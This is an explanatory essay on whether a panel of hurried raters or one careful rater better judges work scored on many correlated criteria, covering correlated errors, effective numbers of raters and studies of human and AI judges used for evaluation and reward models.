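# Many Fallible Raters or One Careful Rater: Judging Work on Many Correlated Criteria

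## Raters, criteria and the idea of pooling

Pooling means combining several people's judgements of the same thing into one, by averaging scores, taking a vote or fitting a statistical model to all the answers. It is an easy way to protect against individual mistakes, and under the right conditions a group of mediocre judges does better than one good judge. *Learning From Crowdsourced Noisy Labels* (Ibrahim, Traganitis and colleagues, 2024) traces the statistical idea to Francis Galton, who wrote in 1907 that the combined guesses of a crowd at an auction came close to the weight of an ox. The crowd only had to estimate one quantity, but essays, medical images and the outputs of AI systems have many qualities that a judge must weigh against each other. On such work, a group can do worse than one person who considers each quality and weighs them properly.

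Suppose a patient asks whether she can drink alcohol while on an antidepressant, and a hospital wants to know how good an AI-written answer is. The hospital cares about five criteria: accuracy, completeness, safety, clarity and tone. It can show the answer to nine hurried raters, who spend two minutes each and return a single score out of ten. Or it can use one careful rater, who spends eighteen minutes, checks the claims against a reference, considers all five criteria and weighs them as the hospital intends. Both options take the same total time. The better one is whichever gives a score closer to the target, the answer's real quality.

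In *Performance of a domain-specific large language model in answering patient questions* (Hish, Nagendran and Compton, 2026), ten psychiatrists rated answers to 38 questions about the antidepressant escitalopram. Some answers came from ChatGPT and others from a specialised model that the researchers had built. The full rubric had six criteria, but the researchers gave the psychiatrists only three (accuracy, completeness and safety) to avoid overwhelming them. The psychiatrists agreed only slightly, with a Kendall's W of 0.110 on a scale from 0 (no agreement) to 1 (perfect agreement). They rated ChatGPT's answers, which were about half as long as the specialised model's, accurate more often (78.9% against 71.6%) but complete less often (56.3% against 70.3%). Which system is better therefore depends on how much weight completeness gets relative to accuracy.

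Cost is usually a reason to choose the hurried option. In *Large language models for frontline healthcare support in low-resource settings*, Rutunda, Williams and colleagues (2026) paid expert evaluators US$9.17 per assessment to score answers to Rwandan health workers' questions against eleven criteria. They calculate that even at a tenth of that price, checking one answer per working day for each of the country's roughly 60,000 community health workers would cost over $13 million a year.

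Developers of AI systems face the same choice on a larger scale, because they train their systems on human ratings. *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues, 2020) describes a method with three steps. First, people compare pairs of outputs and pick the better one. Next, a second model, called the reward model, learns to predict their picks, so it can score any output. The developers then train the system to earn high scores. Mistakes in the ratings can therefore lead the system to learn the wrong behavior. Scalable oversight refers to methods of supervising AI systems on work that people cannot easily judge unaided. *Cognitive Science*, a research agenda from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), lists as an open problem whether pooling several raters' responses would improve alignment.

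### Why pooling should help

Suppose each rater's score equals the true quality plus an error, and the errors are independent with mean zero and variance v. The sum of k errors has variance kv, so their average has variance kv/k² = v/k. Averaging nine raters therefore reduces the typical error to a third of its size. If a hurried rater is typically off by 1.2 points out of ten and the careful rater by 0.5, the average of nine hurried raters is typically off by 0.4, which is more accurate than the careful rater. Six hurried raters would be about as accurate as the careful one.

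For yes-or-no judgements, such as whether an answer is safe to send, the corresponding result is the jury theorem that the Marquis de Condorcet published in 1785. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021) gives two premises, that voters are right or wrong independently of each other and that each has the same probability, above one half, of being right. The probability that the majority is right then rises with the (odd) number of voters and approaches 1. If each of three raters is right 70% of the time, the chance that all three are right is 0.7³ = 0.343 and the chance that exactly two are right is 3 × 0.7² × 0.3 = 0.441, so the majority is right 78.4% of the time. With nine raters the figure is about 90%, and with eleven about 92%. If each rater is right less than half the time, adding raters makes the majority less likely to be right.

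Stiennon and colleagues found some evidence of this gain in practice. Where they had enough repeated labels, the majority choice of three labellers matched the researchers' own choice 77% of the time, against 72% for one labeller. The theorem predicts about 81% from the single-labeller figure of 72%. Shared mistakes among the labellers could explain the shortfall, but so could unreliability in the researchers' choices, since the researchers agreed with each other only 73% of the time. If each comparison has one correct choice and researchers and labellers all err independently, the prediction drops to about 78%. The results are consistent with independent errors, but they are a weak test because the sampling error is several points. The team usually collected only one label per comparison because it preferred more comparisons to more reliable ones.

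### Four premises

The argument for pooling, once it moves from guessing a weight to judging work on many criteria, rests on four premises:

1. The raters' errors are independent. That one rater scored a case too high is no clue to whether the next one did.
2. All the raters are judging the same target.
3. There are enough raters, and enough cases, for the number of criteria.
4. The pooling rule keeps the information that the separate labels contain.

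Raters who never speak to each other can still fail to be independent, since they may share evidence, training or distractions that push them all the same way. Majority voting is the simplest pooling rule, and Ibrahim and colleagues point out that it implicitly treats annotators as independent and equally reliable.

Whether raters share a target depends partly on their values. In *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback* (Jafari, Rust and colleagues, 2026), three certified psychiatrists rated 360 AI responses to mental health prompts on eight criteria, after a 90-minute session to align their use of the scales. About 27% of the variance in a single psychiatrist's ratings reflected differences between the responses. Averaging the three psychiatrists' ratings raised that share to 52.5%, as the standard formula for independent errors predicts. But interviews showed that the psychiatrists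 had three different ideas of a good response. One first asked whether a response could hurt someone, another asked whether it would lead the person to seek help, and the third looked for cultural context and an explicit reminder that the user was talking to an AI. Their average rating therefore scores each response against a compromise that none of them had endorsed. That compromise may be a good target, but someone has to decide to use it.

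Raters don't always disagree this much. In *Cross-sectional comparative evaluation of five large language model–driven chatbots*, five raters judged 220 chatbot answers about vitamin D deficiency in children, and the figure corresponding to the psychiatrists' 27% was about 90% for accuracy. A narrow factual topic probably leaves less room for different ideas of quality than a message from someone in crisis, but the two studies differ in too many other ways to be sure that this explains the gap.

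Liu, Shi and Sun (2026) note in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that the standard reward model assumes all annotators share one preference mechanism. They regard choosing a target as the central statistical difficulty once that assumption is dropped, since the target could be an average, a subgroup's view or an individual's.

The third premise has no counterpart in the ox-weighing story. An estimate of one weight can only be too high or too low, but a rater who must balance five criteria can give too much or too little importance to each of them, in any combination, and the panel has to cancel all of those errors at once. Recovering five unknown weights from overall scores also requires at least five cases if the scores contain no noise, and many more if they do.

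A majority vote of nine raters gives the same verdict whether they split five to four or agree unanimously, although the two results justify very different levels of confidence. Ibrahim and colleagues distinguish between systems that merge the labels for each item and then learn from the merged labels, and systems that learn directly from all the separate labels. The second design often performs better but requires more computation.

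### A model of cases, criteria and raters

A simple model makes these premises precise enough to calculate with. Rater j's label for case i is

y_ij = (θ + b + δ_j)·x_i + c_i + e_ij

and the target, which the label is supposed to match, is θ·x_i. The dot means: multiply each criterion's score by its weight, then add up the results. The symbols stand for the following.

- x_i is the list of the case's true scores on the d criteria. The scores are standardised, meaning that each criterion averages 0 over all cases with a standard deviation of 1. An accuracy of +1 is one standard deviation better than the average answer.
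- Σ is the d-by-d table of correlations between the criteria, with 1s on its diagonal. When a single number serves for every pair of criteria, that number is ρ. These are correlations between the true scores; raters can add more of their own through the halo effect, in which an overall impression colours the score on each criterion.
- θ is the list of intended weights, one per criterion.
- b is shared misweighting, the error in the weights that all the raters make alike.
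- δ_j is rater j's personal departure from those shared weights. It averages zero over raters and has variance τ² on each criterion, independently from one criterion to the next.
- c_i is an error on case i that is common to all the raters, with variance s². A false claim that sounds right to everyone would produce one.
- e_ij is private noise in a single label, such as a slip of attention, with variance σ².

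The number of raters on the panel is k and the number of cases is n.

Suppose, for example, that the hospital's weights are 0.5 for accuracy, 0.3 for completeness, 0.8 for safety, and 0.1 each for clarity and tone. An answer that is pleasant to read but leaves out a warning scores +0.5 on accuracy, −1 on completeness, −1.5 on safety, +1.5 on clarity and +1.5 on tone. Its target value is 0.25 − 0.3 − 1.2 + 0.15 + 0.15 = −0.95, well below average. Hurried readers notice style more easily than omissions, so suppose their shared weights are 0.4, 0.2, 0.4, 0.4 and 0.4. With these weights, they would score the answer +0.6, before any personal quirk or slip. The difference of 1.55 is b·x, the error from shared misweighting alone.

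If the sources of error are unrelated to each other and to the case's scores, one rater's average squared error over many cases is

bᵀΣb + dτ² + s² + σ²

where bᵀΣb is the variance of b·x from case to case. The term dτ² appears because each of the d criteria adds τ² of personal misweighting, so longer rubrics give individual raters more room to go astray. With uncorrelated criteria, the shared weights above contribute 0.36. Add τ² = 0.02 on each of five criteria, s² = 0.09 and σ² = 0.40, and the total is 0.95, when the target itself has a variance of 1. Dividing 0.95 by nine would give a splendid 0.11, but only the personal and private parts, 0.50 of the total, are independent from rater to rater.

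Few studies can separate these parts, so it is hard to say how large each is in real data. Borgohain and Mariathas (2026), in *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench*, analysed 60,896 judgements by 186 physicians of whether AI answers to health questions met particular criteria. The physician's identity, which captures general leniency, explained 2.4% of the variance, and the criterion explained 15.8%. They attribute the remaining 81.8% to how individual physicians respond to individual cases and to inconsistency within one person, which would correspond roughly to δ_j·x_i and e_ij here. This overstates the noise, because their statistical model has no term for the case itself, so the remainder also contains real differences between good and bad answers. Two physicians disagreed on the same case about 22% of the time, which implies that disagreement makes up roughly three-fifths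 of all the variance. Errors common to all the physicians would look like agreement, so no analysis of this type can reveal b or c.

The model has no term for leniency. Differences in leniency were small among those physicians, but the most and least generous of Jafari and colleagues' psychiatrists differed by about half a point on a five-point scale. A weighted sum also cannot express a veto, though a hospital might reject a dangerous answer however clear and kind it is. These simplifications are tolerable for comparing panels with single raters, and the weighted sum has a practical precedent, since Liu and colleagues present the simplest reward model as a weighted sum of an output's features.

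### Carefulness as closeness to the target

A careful rater here is someone whose labels have a small average squared distance from θ·x because they examine every criterion and weigh it as intended. The definition does not depend on rank or pay. The three psychiatrists had comparable credentials, yet their average scores on the criterion of boundaries and disclaimers ranged from 2.13 to 3.82 out of five. Whatever the right average is, at least one of them missed it by more than 0.8 points.

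Reliability is how far raters agree with one another, and it does not establish validity, which is how far their ratings measure the target. Narayanan (2026), in *Agreement With Humans Is Not a Property of the Judge*, compared two panels, three experts and five crowdworkers, that had rated the same 1,600 machine-written summaries on four criteria. The crowdworkers were consistent with one another, as one worker's scores correlated at 0.61 to 0.63 with the average of the other four. But the crowdworkers' average had almost no correlation with the experts' average, between 0.006 and 0.072 depending on the criterion, so at least one panel was reliably measuring something other than the intended quality.

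Narayanan does not claim that either panel was correct. The crowd's scores did not distinguish between the 16 systems that had written the summaries, which weakly suggests that the crowd was wrong. But the experts had seen each other's first-round scores before settling on their own, which would raise their agreement whether or not they were right. To find out which raters are careful, we need some cases whose quality is known by other means.

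## Shared errors and the number of independent opinions in a panel

In the hospital example, averaging the scores of nine hurried raters reduces the independent part of their squared error from 0.50 to 0.056 but leaves the shared part at 0.45. The panel's average squared error is therefore 0.506, compared with 0.95 for a single hurried rater. Two raters who each had the same 0.95 error, but whose errors were fully independent, would do slightly better, at 0.475.

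The benefit of a larger panel depends on the rater-error correlation, r, which measures how much two raters err in the same direction on the same cases. In the hospital example, r is 0.45/0.95, or about 0.47.

### The variance of an average of correlated errors

Suppose each of k raters makes errors with mean zero and variance v, and the errors of any two raters correlate at r. The variance of a sum is the sum of the variances plus the covariance of every ordered pair. There are k variances of size v and k(k−1) ordered pairs, each with covariance rv, so the sum of the errors has variance

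kv + k(k−1)rv

The average is the sum divided by k, which divides the variance by k²:

v/k + (k−1)rv/k = v[r + (1−r)/k]

When r = 0, the variance is v/k. When r is positive, adding raters shrinks the second term but not the first, so the variance never falls below rv.

The effective number of raters is the number of independent raters that would be as accurate as the actual panel. Since m independent raters have variance v/m, setting v/m equal to the panel's variance gives

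m = k/(1 + (k−1)r)

As k grows, m approaches 1/r. If r is 0.2, a thousand raters are worth just under five independent ones.

If the raters' variances and correlations are unequal, little changes except that the floor becomes the average covariance between raters. The assumption that errors average zero matters more. If every rater is half a point too generous on every case, r doesn't change, because a correlation only measures how errors vary around their averages. But this shared bias adds 0.25 to the panel's squared error, however many raters it has.

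### The break-even between a panel and a careful rater

A careful rater beats a panel of k hurried ones when the careful rater's error variance is below v[r + (1−r)/k]. If that variance is below rv, the careful rater beats a panel of any size. The last two columns below show these conditions in terms of typical errors, which are the square roots of the variances.

| r | Effective raters, k = 3 | k = 9 | k = 30 | No limit on k | To beat nine raters, a careful rater's typical error must be smaller by | To beat any panel |
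|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3 | 9 | 30 | no ceiling | 67% | impossible |
| 0.1 | 2.5 | 5.0 | 7.7 | 10 | 55% | 68% |
| 0.2 | 2.1 | 3.5 | 4.4 | 5 | 46% | 55% |
| 0.39 | 1.7 | 2.2 | 2.4 | 2.6 | 32% | 38% |
| 0.6 | 1.4 | 1.6 | 1.6 | 1.7 | 20% | 23% |

The value r = 0.39 in the table is close to the correlation that one experiment, described below, found among AI raters. The average of nine such raters has a variance of v(0.39 + 0.61/9) = 0.458v, about the same as the average of 2.2 independent raters. The square root of 0.458 is 0.68, so one careful rater is more accurate than the nine raters' average if the careful rater's typical error is about a third smaller than a hurried rater's.

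Even a small correlation between raters' errors can reverse the comparison between a hurried panel and one careful rater. If errors are independent, the average of about six hurried raters, each typically off by 1.2 points, is as accurate as a careful rater who is typically off by 0.5. If the hurried raters' errors correlate at 0.07, matching the careful rater takes nine of them, and above 0.17 no number is enough. At 0.39, the average of nine hurried raters is typically off by 0.81 points, and adding more raters can't reduce that below 0.75.

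Like carefulness, r can only be measured on cases whose target value is known.

### Earlier work on dependent experts

Decision analysts reached these results decades ago. Clemen and Winkler (1985), in *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources*, modelled sources whose estimation errors have a joint distribution, focusing on the multivariate normal. They showed that a set of dependent sources is equivalent to a smaller number of independent ones, and called the upper bounds on precision "remarkably low". *Why Are Experts Correlated?* (Broomell and Budescu, 2009) reproduces their formula, which is the effective number of raters given above.

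Hogarth had approached the problem in 1978 from the side of validity, asking how strongly a panel's average correlates with the target. Let q be the average correlation between one rater's labels and the target, and let a be the average correlation between two raters' labels. If the labels all have variance 1, their average has variance (1 + (k−1)a)/k and still has covariance q with a target of variance 1. The panel's validity is therefore

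q√k / √(1 + (k−1)a)

The panel's validity cannot exceed q/√a. A careful rater whose labels correlate with the target more strongly than that is more valid than a panel of any size. Hogarth concluded that adding an expert who lowers the average correlation among the panel's members can be worth more than adding a very accurate one who does not. According to Broomell and Budescu, a later study by Ashton confirmed the model's main predictions even where some of its assumptions failed.

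In one of Broomell and Budescu's examples, thirteen managers and sales staff at *Time* magazine forecast how many pages it would sell in a year, and their forecasts correlated at 0.60 on average. By Hogarth's formula, averaging four forecasts raises validity by 20% over a typical individual's, averaging all thirteen raises it by 26%, and averaging an unlimited number would raise it by 29%. Broomell and Budescu also list correlations of 0.76 to 0.79 between medical experts, 0.82 to 0.96 in economic modelling and 0.84 to 0.97 in sports forecasting. They infer that consulting many experts is often not worthwhile.

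These numbers are correlations between opinions, not between errors. Suppose raters' errors are as variable as the target and unrelated to it. Two raters with completely independent errors will still correlate at 0.5, because half the variance of each label comes from the truth. Putting 0.5 into 1/r would suggest a ceiling of two effective raters, when there is no ceiling. Broomell and Budescu call Hogarth's formula and Clemen and Winkler's "essentially, equivalent", and the algebra is the same, but the correlation means something different in each. High agreement between doctors does imply that a second doctor adds little, but it doesn't show whether the first was already nearly right or both make the same mistakes.

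### Votes instead of averages

*The Condorcet Jury Theorem, Free Speech and Correlated Votes* (Ladha, 1991) extended Condorcet's theorem on yes-or-no judgements to voters who are not independent. According to the summary of the published 1992 version in *Aggregation of Correlated Votes and Condorcet's Jury Theorem* (Kaniovski, 2008), the theorem still holds if the average correlation between votes stays below an upper bound, and this bound is lower for larger juries.

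The accuracy of a majority depends on more than the correlation between pairs of votes. If three raters are each right 70% of the time and vote independently, their majority is right 78.4% of the time. If each pair of votes instead has a correlation of r = 1/3, the majority's accuracy depends on the rest of the joint distribution, and Kaniovski proves theorems for two possibilities. In the first, all correlations among three or more votes are zero, and the majority's accuracy is 0.784 − 0.252r. This equals 70% at r = 1/3, so the two extra raters add nothing. The second theorem uses the distribution closest to independence (by squared differences) that has the required correlations, and the majority is still right 78.4% of the time.

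In the first of these distributions, adding raters can reduce accuracy. At a correlation of 0.3, three raters who are each 70% accurate reach 70.8% by majority vote, while five reach only 67.8%. Kaniovski shows that enlarging such a jury eventually helps, though large juries in this family of distributions can only be weakly correlated. Other jury theorems start from different premises but are similarly pessimistic. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy mentions some in which a small group is optimal and others in which even enormous groups remain fallible. So r determines the value of a panel when its ratings are averaged. It is also a good warning sign for majority votes, but only an experiment can show how much accuracy is lost to shared errors.

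### Nine AI raters

In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) ran such an experiment with nine AI models from seven developers, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Alibaba. The models judged 1,000 cases from each of three natural language inference datasets. In MNLI and SNLI, a rater decides whether one sentence implies another, contradicts it or leaves it open. In AlphaNLI, a rater chooses which of two hypotheses better explains what happened between two observations. Each case had labels from 100 people, and the most common label counted as the correct answer.

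Kohli recorded whether each model was right or wrong on every case, correlated these records for all 36 pairs of models, and put the average correlation into the formula for the effective number of raters. Kohli then simulated what independent voting would have achieved by drawing each model's label separately, using that model's pattern of mistakes on cases of similar difficulty, and taking a majority vote.

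| | MNLI | SNLI | AlphaNLI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average error correlation | 0.391 | 0.354 | 0.328 |
| Effective number of raters | 2.18 | 2.35 | 2.48 |
| Accuracy expected from independent votes | 94.0% | 91.7% | 96.3% |
| Actual accuracy of the nine-model majority | 72.0% | 77.7% | 88.7% |
| Accuracy of the best single model | 71.8% | 84.2% | 91.2% |

The panel's accuracy was 8 to 22 percentage points lower than it would have been if the models' errors were independent. The best single model matched the panel on MNLI and clearly beat it on the other two datasets. On MNLI, all nine models were wrong on 51 of the 1,000 cases, while independent errors would have produced fewer than one such case. When all nine models gave the same label, they were right 90.9% of the time, compared with about 99.98% for nine independent raters of the same quality.

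Some cases are harder than others, and this alone makes errors coincide. Kohli's simulation allowed for difficulty by sorting cases by how much the human labellers disagreed. Difficulty measured this way explained only 7% of the shortfall on MNLI (13.5% with finer sorting). This correction would miss cases that people find easy and AI models find hard. But the reason errors coincide doesn't matter to someone deciding how many raters to pay for.

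A more serious worry is that the "correct" answer is just the most popular one. If the crowd was wrong on a case, or the case has two defensible answers, several models could give a good answer and all be marked wrong. Of the 51 cases that every model got wrong, 36 were in the third where people disagreed most. Two other results limit how much of the shared error this can explain. On the 179 cases where at least 80% of people agreed, the effective number of raters rose only to 2.67. Kohli also tested the models on RewardBench, a set of paired AI answers in which the better one is fixed in advance, and found 1.99 effective raters. The panel chose correctly 92.7% of the time on that set, against 95.5% for the best single model.

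Rewording the instructions or making the models' output more random hardly changed the correlation. Asking the models to reason step by step raised it to 0.456 and lowered the panel's accuracy on MNLI to 69.2%. Choosing models from different developers helped little, since pairs from the same developer correlated only 0.047 more than pairs from different ones. The most correlated pair was Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, at 0.60.

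Kohli also tried more sophisticated ways of combining the labels. One estimated each model's pattern of mistakes from the labels alone, and another used the correct answers to give more accurate models more weight. At best, these methods closed 11% of the shortfall. A third method, which set the weights according to the correlations between models, closed 21% on RewardBench but did worse than a plain majority vote on AlphaNLI. On MNLI, at least one model had the right answer in about 230 of the 280 cases the panel got wrong, but the weightings corrected very few of them. No weighting could have corrected the remaining 50 or so, because every model was wrong.

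### Thirty-two AI raters and three effective numbers

The effective number of raters depends on what the panel is estimating. Li, Yu and Li (2026) demonstrated this in *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?*, which tested 32 newer models on the same three types of task, again with 1,000 cases each. When they counted only right and wrong answers, as Kohli did, they found 1.97, 2.23 and 2.00 effective raters. By the formula, these values imply average error correlations of 0.43 to 0.49. The newer models evidently did not make more independent mistakes, and more than tripling the size of the panel did not increase the effective number.

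Li and colleagues' second measure compares the panel's votes with the full spread of human opinion. Suppose 60% of people choose the first label for a case, 30% the second and 10% the third. A panel that splits 90%, 10% and 0% misses these shares by 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1, a total squared error of 0.14. The votes of m randomly chosen people would have an expected squared error of (1 − 0.6² − 0.3² − 0.1²)/m, or 0.54/m. That equals 0.14 when m is about 3.9, so on this case the panel is about as accurate as four random people. Li and colleagues made the same comparison using averages over all the cases and found that the 32 models matched the accuracy of 2.30, 3.75 and 3.44 human labels per case. They estimate that an unlimited panel would reach only 2.39, 3.99 and 3.66, assuming that further models would resemble the existing ones.

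The third measure captures how varied the models' departures from human opinion are, and gives 4.24, 6.46 and 6.50. It is higher largely because it uses the average squared correlation instead of the plain average in the ordinary formula. Squaring shrinks any number between 0 and 1, so 0.39 becomes 0.15. It also discards the sign, although only errors in opposite directions cancel when averaged. Li and colleagues construct a four-rater panel in which variety rises from 2 to 2.29 while the squared error of the average rises by 25%, so a more varied panel can be less accurate. The choice between a panel and a careful rater depends on error against the target, so the first measure is relevant when each case has a single right answer, and the second when the target is the spread of opinion.

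### Choosing the best rater in hindsight

Kohli could only identify the best single model by scoring all nine against the correct answers, which someone setting up a panel doesn't have. The best model also varied by dataset, with Qwen3-32B the most accurate on MNLI and Claude Sonnet 4.5 on SNLI. Picking Claude for its SNLI accuracy would have given 68.3% on MNLI, 3.7 points below the panel. The average model scored 67.5% on MNLI, so the panel beat a randomly picked model by 4.5 points on average.

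Averaging estimates is generally more accurate than picking one at random. *Intuitions About Combining Opinions: Misappreciation of the Averaging Principle* attributes this advantage to "bracketing". When two estimates fall on opposite sides of the truth, their errors partly cancel, so their average must be more accurate than the two judges are on average. Shared errors make bracketing rarer. If errors are normally distributed, two independent raters bracket the truth half the time, while two whose errors correlate at 0.39 do so 37% of the time.

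The hindsight objection therefore refutes the claim that a single rater is always the better choice. The break-even still holds, because it only requires knowing the careful rater's error well enough to compare it with the panel's. A test on a few hundred cases with known answers would detect a lead as large as the best model's 6.5 points on SNLI, but not the 0.2-point gap on MNLI, where the choice hardly matters.

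### Whether people share errors as AI models do

AI models learn from overlapping data, so people's mistakes might be more independent. Kohli reports 5.79, 4.78 and 4.03 effective raters for people on the three datasets, about twice the figures for the models, and takes this to suggest that the problem is specific to AI. But for each case, Kohli drew ten labels from the pooled human answers and treated them as the work of ten interchangeable raters, rather than following real individuals from case to case. If the formula used k = 10, the implied correlations are about 0.08, 0.12 and 0.16, and nine people would be equivalent to 5.5, 4.6 and 3.9 independent ones.

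The scoring also favours people, because it treats the majority of the same human labels as the correct answer. When most people make the same mistake, the method counts it as correct and marks down any AI model that avoids the mistake. Ten random draws represent a panel of strangers, and colleagues with the same training may well share more errors. People may still be more independent than AI models, but we can't tell from these figures by how much.

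Better evidence comes from tasks where the truth is known independently of the raters. Cooke (2025), in *Wisdom or Madness*, analysed expert forecasts of quantities whose true values later became known. The accuracy of one expert's central estimates was only modestly related to the accuracy of another's, and agreement among experts did not predict how well a panel performed. Miller compared individual and majority answers on a large number of multiple-choice tests and found that the majority always did substantially better than the average individual. Mannes, Soll and Larrick (2012), in *The Wisdom of Small Crowds*, found in experimental and archival data that the average of three to six well-chosen experts' judgments was almost certain to be more accurate than the judgments of the best members.

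These results are evidence against applying the AI correlations to people. To beat nine hurried raters, a careful rater needs a typical error 55% smaller than a single hurried rater's at r = 0.1, compared with 32% smaller at r = 0.39. But raters who judge an essay or a medical answer can also make the same mistake in weighting the criteria, which would raise r.

### Choosing a better panel

One remedy for shared errors is to pick raters who make different mistakes. Kohli calculates that cutting the correlation among nine models' errors from 0.39 to 0.20 would raise the number of effective raters from 2.2 to 3.5. Removing raters can also help. For six of the nine models, dropping that model alone made the majority vote on MNLI more accurate, by up to 1.3 points.

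Li and colleagues tested this remedy more systematically by examining every panel of five and of seven among their 32 models. They added a fourth dataset, in which raters judge whether online comments are toxic. Starting with the five or seven most accurate models, they replaced at most two to find the most varied panel that was more accurate than the original. Their measure of variety rose by 25% to 56%, and accuracy by 0.1 to 1.1 percentage points. The models they removed ranked between first and sixth in individual accuracy, and the replacements between 15th and 32nd. This fits Hogarth's conclusion that a less accurate expert can be worth adding if that expert lowers the panel's average correlation.

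The accuracy gains are weak evidence, because Li and colleagues searched several thousand panels and evaluated the winners on the same 1,000 cases. A search that large could easily produce gains of a point or less by chance. The gains in variety are too large to dismiss as chance, though they would probably shrink on new cases. The swaps also raised the second measure, the number of random human labels that a panel is worth, by 11% to 33%.

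Panels of human experts may need a different selection rule. In *Multiple Experts vs. Multiple Methods*, a study of people estimating correlations, the panel improved most when it was restricted to those who did particularly well individually. This is consistent with the AI result because, in Hogarth's formula, individual accuracy and low correlation between raters both improve a panel. Accuracy should matter more when individuals differ widely in skill, and low correlation should matter more when the best raters tend to make the same mistakes.

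In Li and colleagues' data, five selected models reproduced the spread of human opinion on MNLI and on the toxic comments better than all 32 together. Even so, across all four datasets the improved panels were worth only 1.5 to 3.4 random human labels per case.

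## How many raters many criteria require

A rater can give the wrong weight to each criterion added to a rubric, so a panel large enough to judge essays on four criteria may be too small for forty. How much larger the panel must be depends on how a rater's mistakes grow with the number of criteria, and on whether each rater understands all the criteria or only some.

### The panel's error in four terms

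When k raters score the same case, their average label misses the target by

b·x_i + c_i + δ̄·x_i + ē_i

where δ̄ is the average of their personal misweightings and ē_i is the average of their private slips. The four parts are unrelated to one another, so the average squared error is the sum of their variances.

The first two parts are the same for every rater. Averaging identical numbers changes nothing, so they contribute bᵀΣb and s², as they do for a single rater. Private slips are independent, so they contribute σ²/k. Each entry of δ̄ likewise has variance τ²/k. Averaged over all the panels one might recruit, δ̄·x_i contributes τ²/k times the sum of the diagonal of Σ, which consists of d ones. (The other entries of Σ drop out because a rater's misweightings of different criteria are independent.) The panel's average squared error is therefore

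bᵀΣb + s² + dτ²/k + σ²/k

For nine of the hospital's hurried raters, the last two terms are 0.011 and 0.044, and the two shared terms make up the rest of the panel's 0.506. Even a hundred raters would only reduce the total to 0.455.

The last two terms both shrink with k, but they affect comparisons over many cases differently. Private slips vary from case to case, so they largely cancel when a hospital compares two AI systems on a thousand answers. The panel's leftover misweighting, δ̄, is the same in every case. If the panel happens to overvalue clarity, it will favour the system that writes more clearly across all thousand answers, and only more raters can reduce that error.

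A longer rubric can also make a panel look better than it is. If the hospital had 40 criteria and the other quantities stayed the same, personal misweighting would rise from 0.10 to 0.80 per rater, and the rater-error correlation would fall from 0.47 to 0.27. The lower correlation would raise the effective number of raters, but the nine-rater panel's error would also rise, from 0.506 to 0.583.

### Growth in proportion to the number of criteria

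To keep dτ²/k within a tolerance t, a panel needs at least dτ²/t raters. If τ² is 0.05 and the tolerance is 0.1, it needs half as many raters as criteria: 2 for 4 criteria and 20 for 40. If the tolerance must also cover private slips with a variance of 0.40, the panel needs 6 raters for 4 criteria and 24 for 40. At two minutes per rater, judging one case would then take 12 or 48 minutes of total rater time. One careful rater is more efficient if they can reach the same accuracy in less time.

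This calculation keeps the target's variance fixed at 1 as criteria are added, which is reasonable if the hospital always scores answers out of ten. If the variance grew in proportion to d, and the tolerance grew with it, the required number of raters would not change.

The calculation also assumes that misweighting per criterion stays the same however many criteria there are, which is harder to defend. Suppose the criteria are uncorrelated and equally important. For the target to have variance 1, each weight must be 1/√d, or 0.5 with four criteria and 0.16 with forty. A τ² of 0.05 corresponds to a typical misweighting of 0.22, which is less than half the correct weight with four criteria but larger than the correct weight with forty. If misweightings are normally distributed, a rater with forty criteria would give about a quarter of them negative weight, marking work down for doing better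 on them, which is unlikely for someone who has read the rubric.

If raters instead misjudge each weight by a typical 45% of its size, their total misweighting is about 0.2 whether there are four criteria or forty. Two raters are then enough to keep this part of the error within the tolerance in both cases. So the required number of raters grows with d only if a rater's total misweighting does.

Limited attention is one reason the number of raters needed might grow with the number of criteria. Suppose each rater notices a random m of the d criteria, weighs those correctly and ignores the rest. The panel's scores are then too small on average, but multiplying them by d/m corrects this. Each criterion then gets d/m times its correct weight with probability m/d and no weight otherwise, so its weight is right on average and has a variance of d/m − 1 times the correct weight squared. When the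 criteria are uncorrelated, the squared weights add up to 1, so one rater's total misweighting, the sum of these variances, is d/m − 1. If raters notice five criteria, this is 1 for a ten-item rubric and 7 for a forty-item one. Averaging divides it by the number of raters, so keeping it within 0.1 takes 10 raters for the shorter rubric and 70 for the longer one. Hish and colleagues evidently expected limited attention to be a problem when they halved their psychiatrists' rubric.

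### Misweightings that do not cancel

The formula also assumes that raters' personal weights are scattered around a common set. *The Multidimensional Wisdom of Crowds* (Welinder, Branson and colleagues, 2010) studies what happens when raters fall into groups. In its model, which is close to the one used here, an image is a list of visual attributes. Each rater perceives a noisy version of that list, applies personal weights and answers yes if the result passes a personal threshold.

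In one experiment, raters sorted 200 pictures of invented creatures called greebles into two classes, with 20 raters per picture. The researchers told some raters that the classes differed in height and others that they differed in colour. The model recovered the two groups of raters from the yes-or-no labels alone.

In a second experiment, 40 raters looked at each of 240 real photographs and said whether they could see a duck. Of the photographs, 100 showed ducks, 50 showed Canada geese, 50 showed red-necked grebes and 40 showed no clearly visible bird. The majority was right on 68.3% of the images, while answering "no" every time would have scored 58.3%. GLAD, an earlier method that gives each image a single difficulty and each rater a single level of skill, reached 60.4%. Welinder and colleagues' model reached 75.4%.

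Forty labels per image is far more than most projects buy, so a shortage of raters does not explain the majority's poor result. The model separated the raters into three main groups: people who counted only ducks as ducks, people who also counted grebes, and people who counted both grebes and geese. Everyone who takes grebes for ducks mislabels the same 50 photographs, so recruiting more such people only enlarges the wrong majority. In the four-term formula, a mistake that most of the panel makes belongs to b, which does not shrink as raters are added. Separating the groups raised accuracy by seven percentage points, but a quarter of the answers were still wrong, perhaps because the labels alone cannot show which group identifies ducks correctly.

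### Many raters with few labels each

A fixed budget can pay for a few raters who each label many cases or for many raters who each label a few. Barreto, Dumoulin and colleagues (2025), in *Capturing Individual Human Preferences with Reward Features*, analysed this choice for reward models that adapt to individual users. They bounded the gap between a model's average error on the labels it has and its average error over the whole population. If k raters give L labels each, the size of the gap depends mainly on the square root of

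(W/L + B)/k

where W is the variance of the error within one person's labels and B is the variance of its average between people. More labels per rater reduce only the first part. However large L becomes, B/k remains, just as dτ²/k remains when a fixed panel labels more cases.

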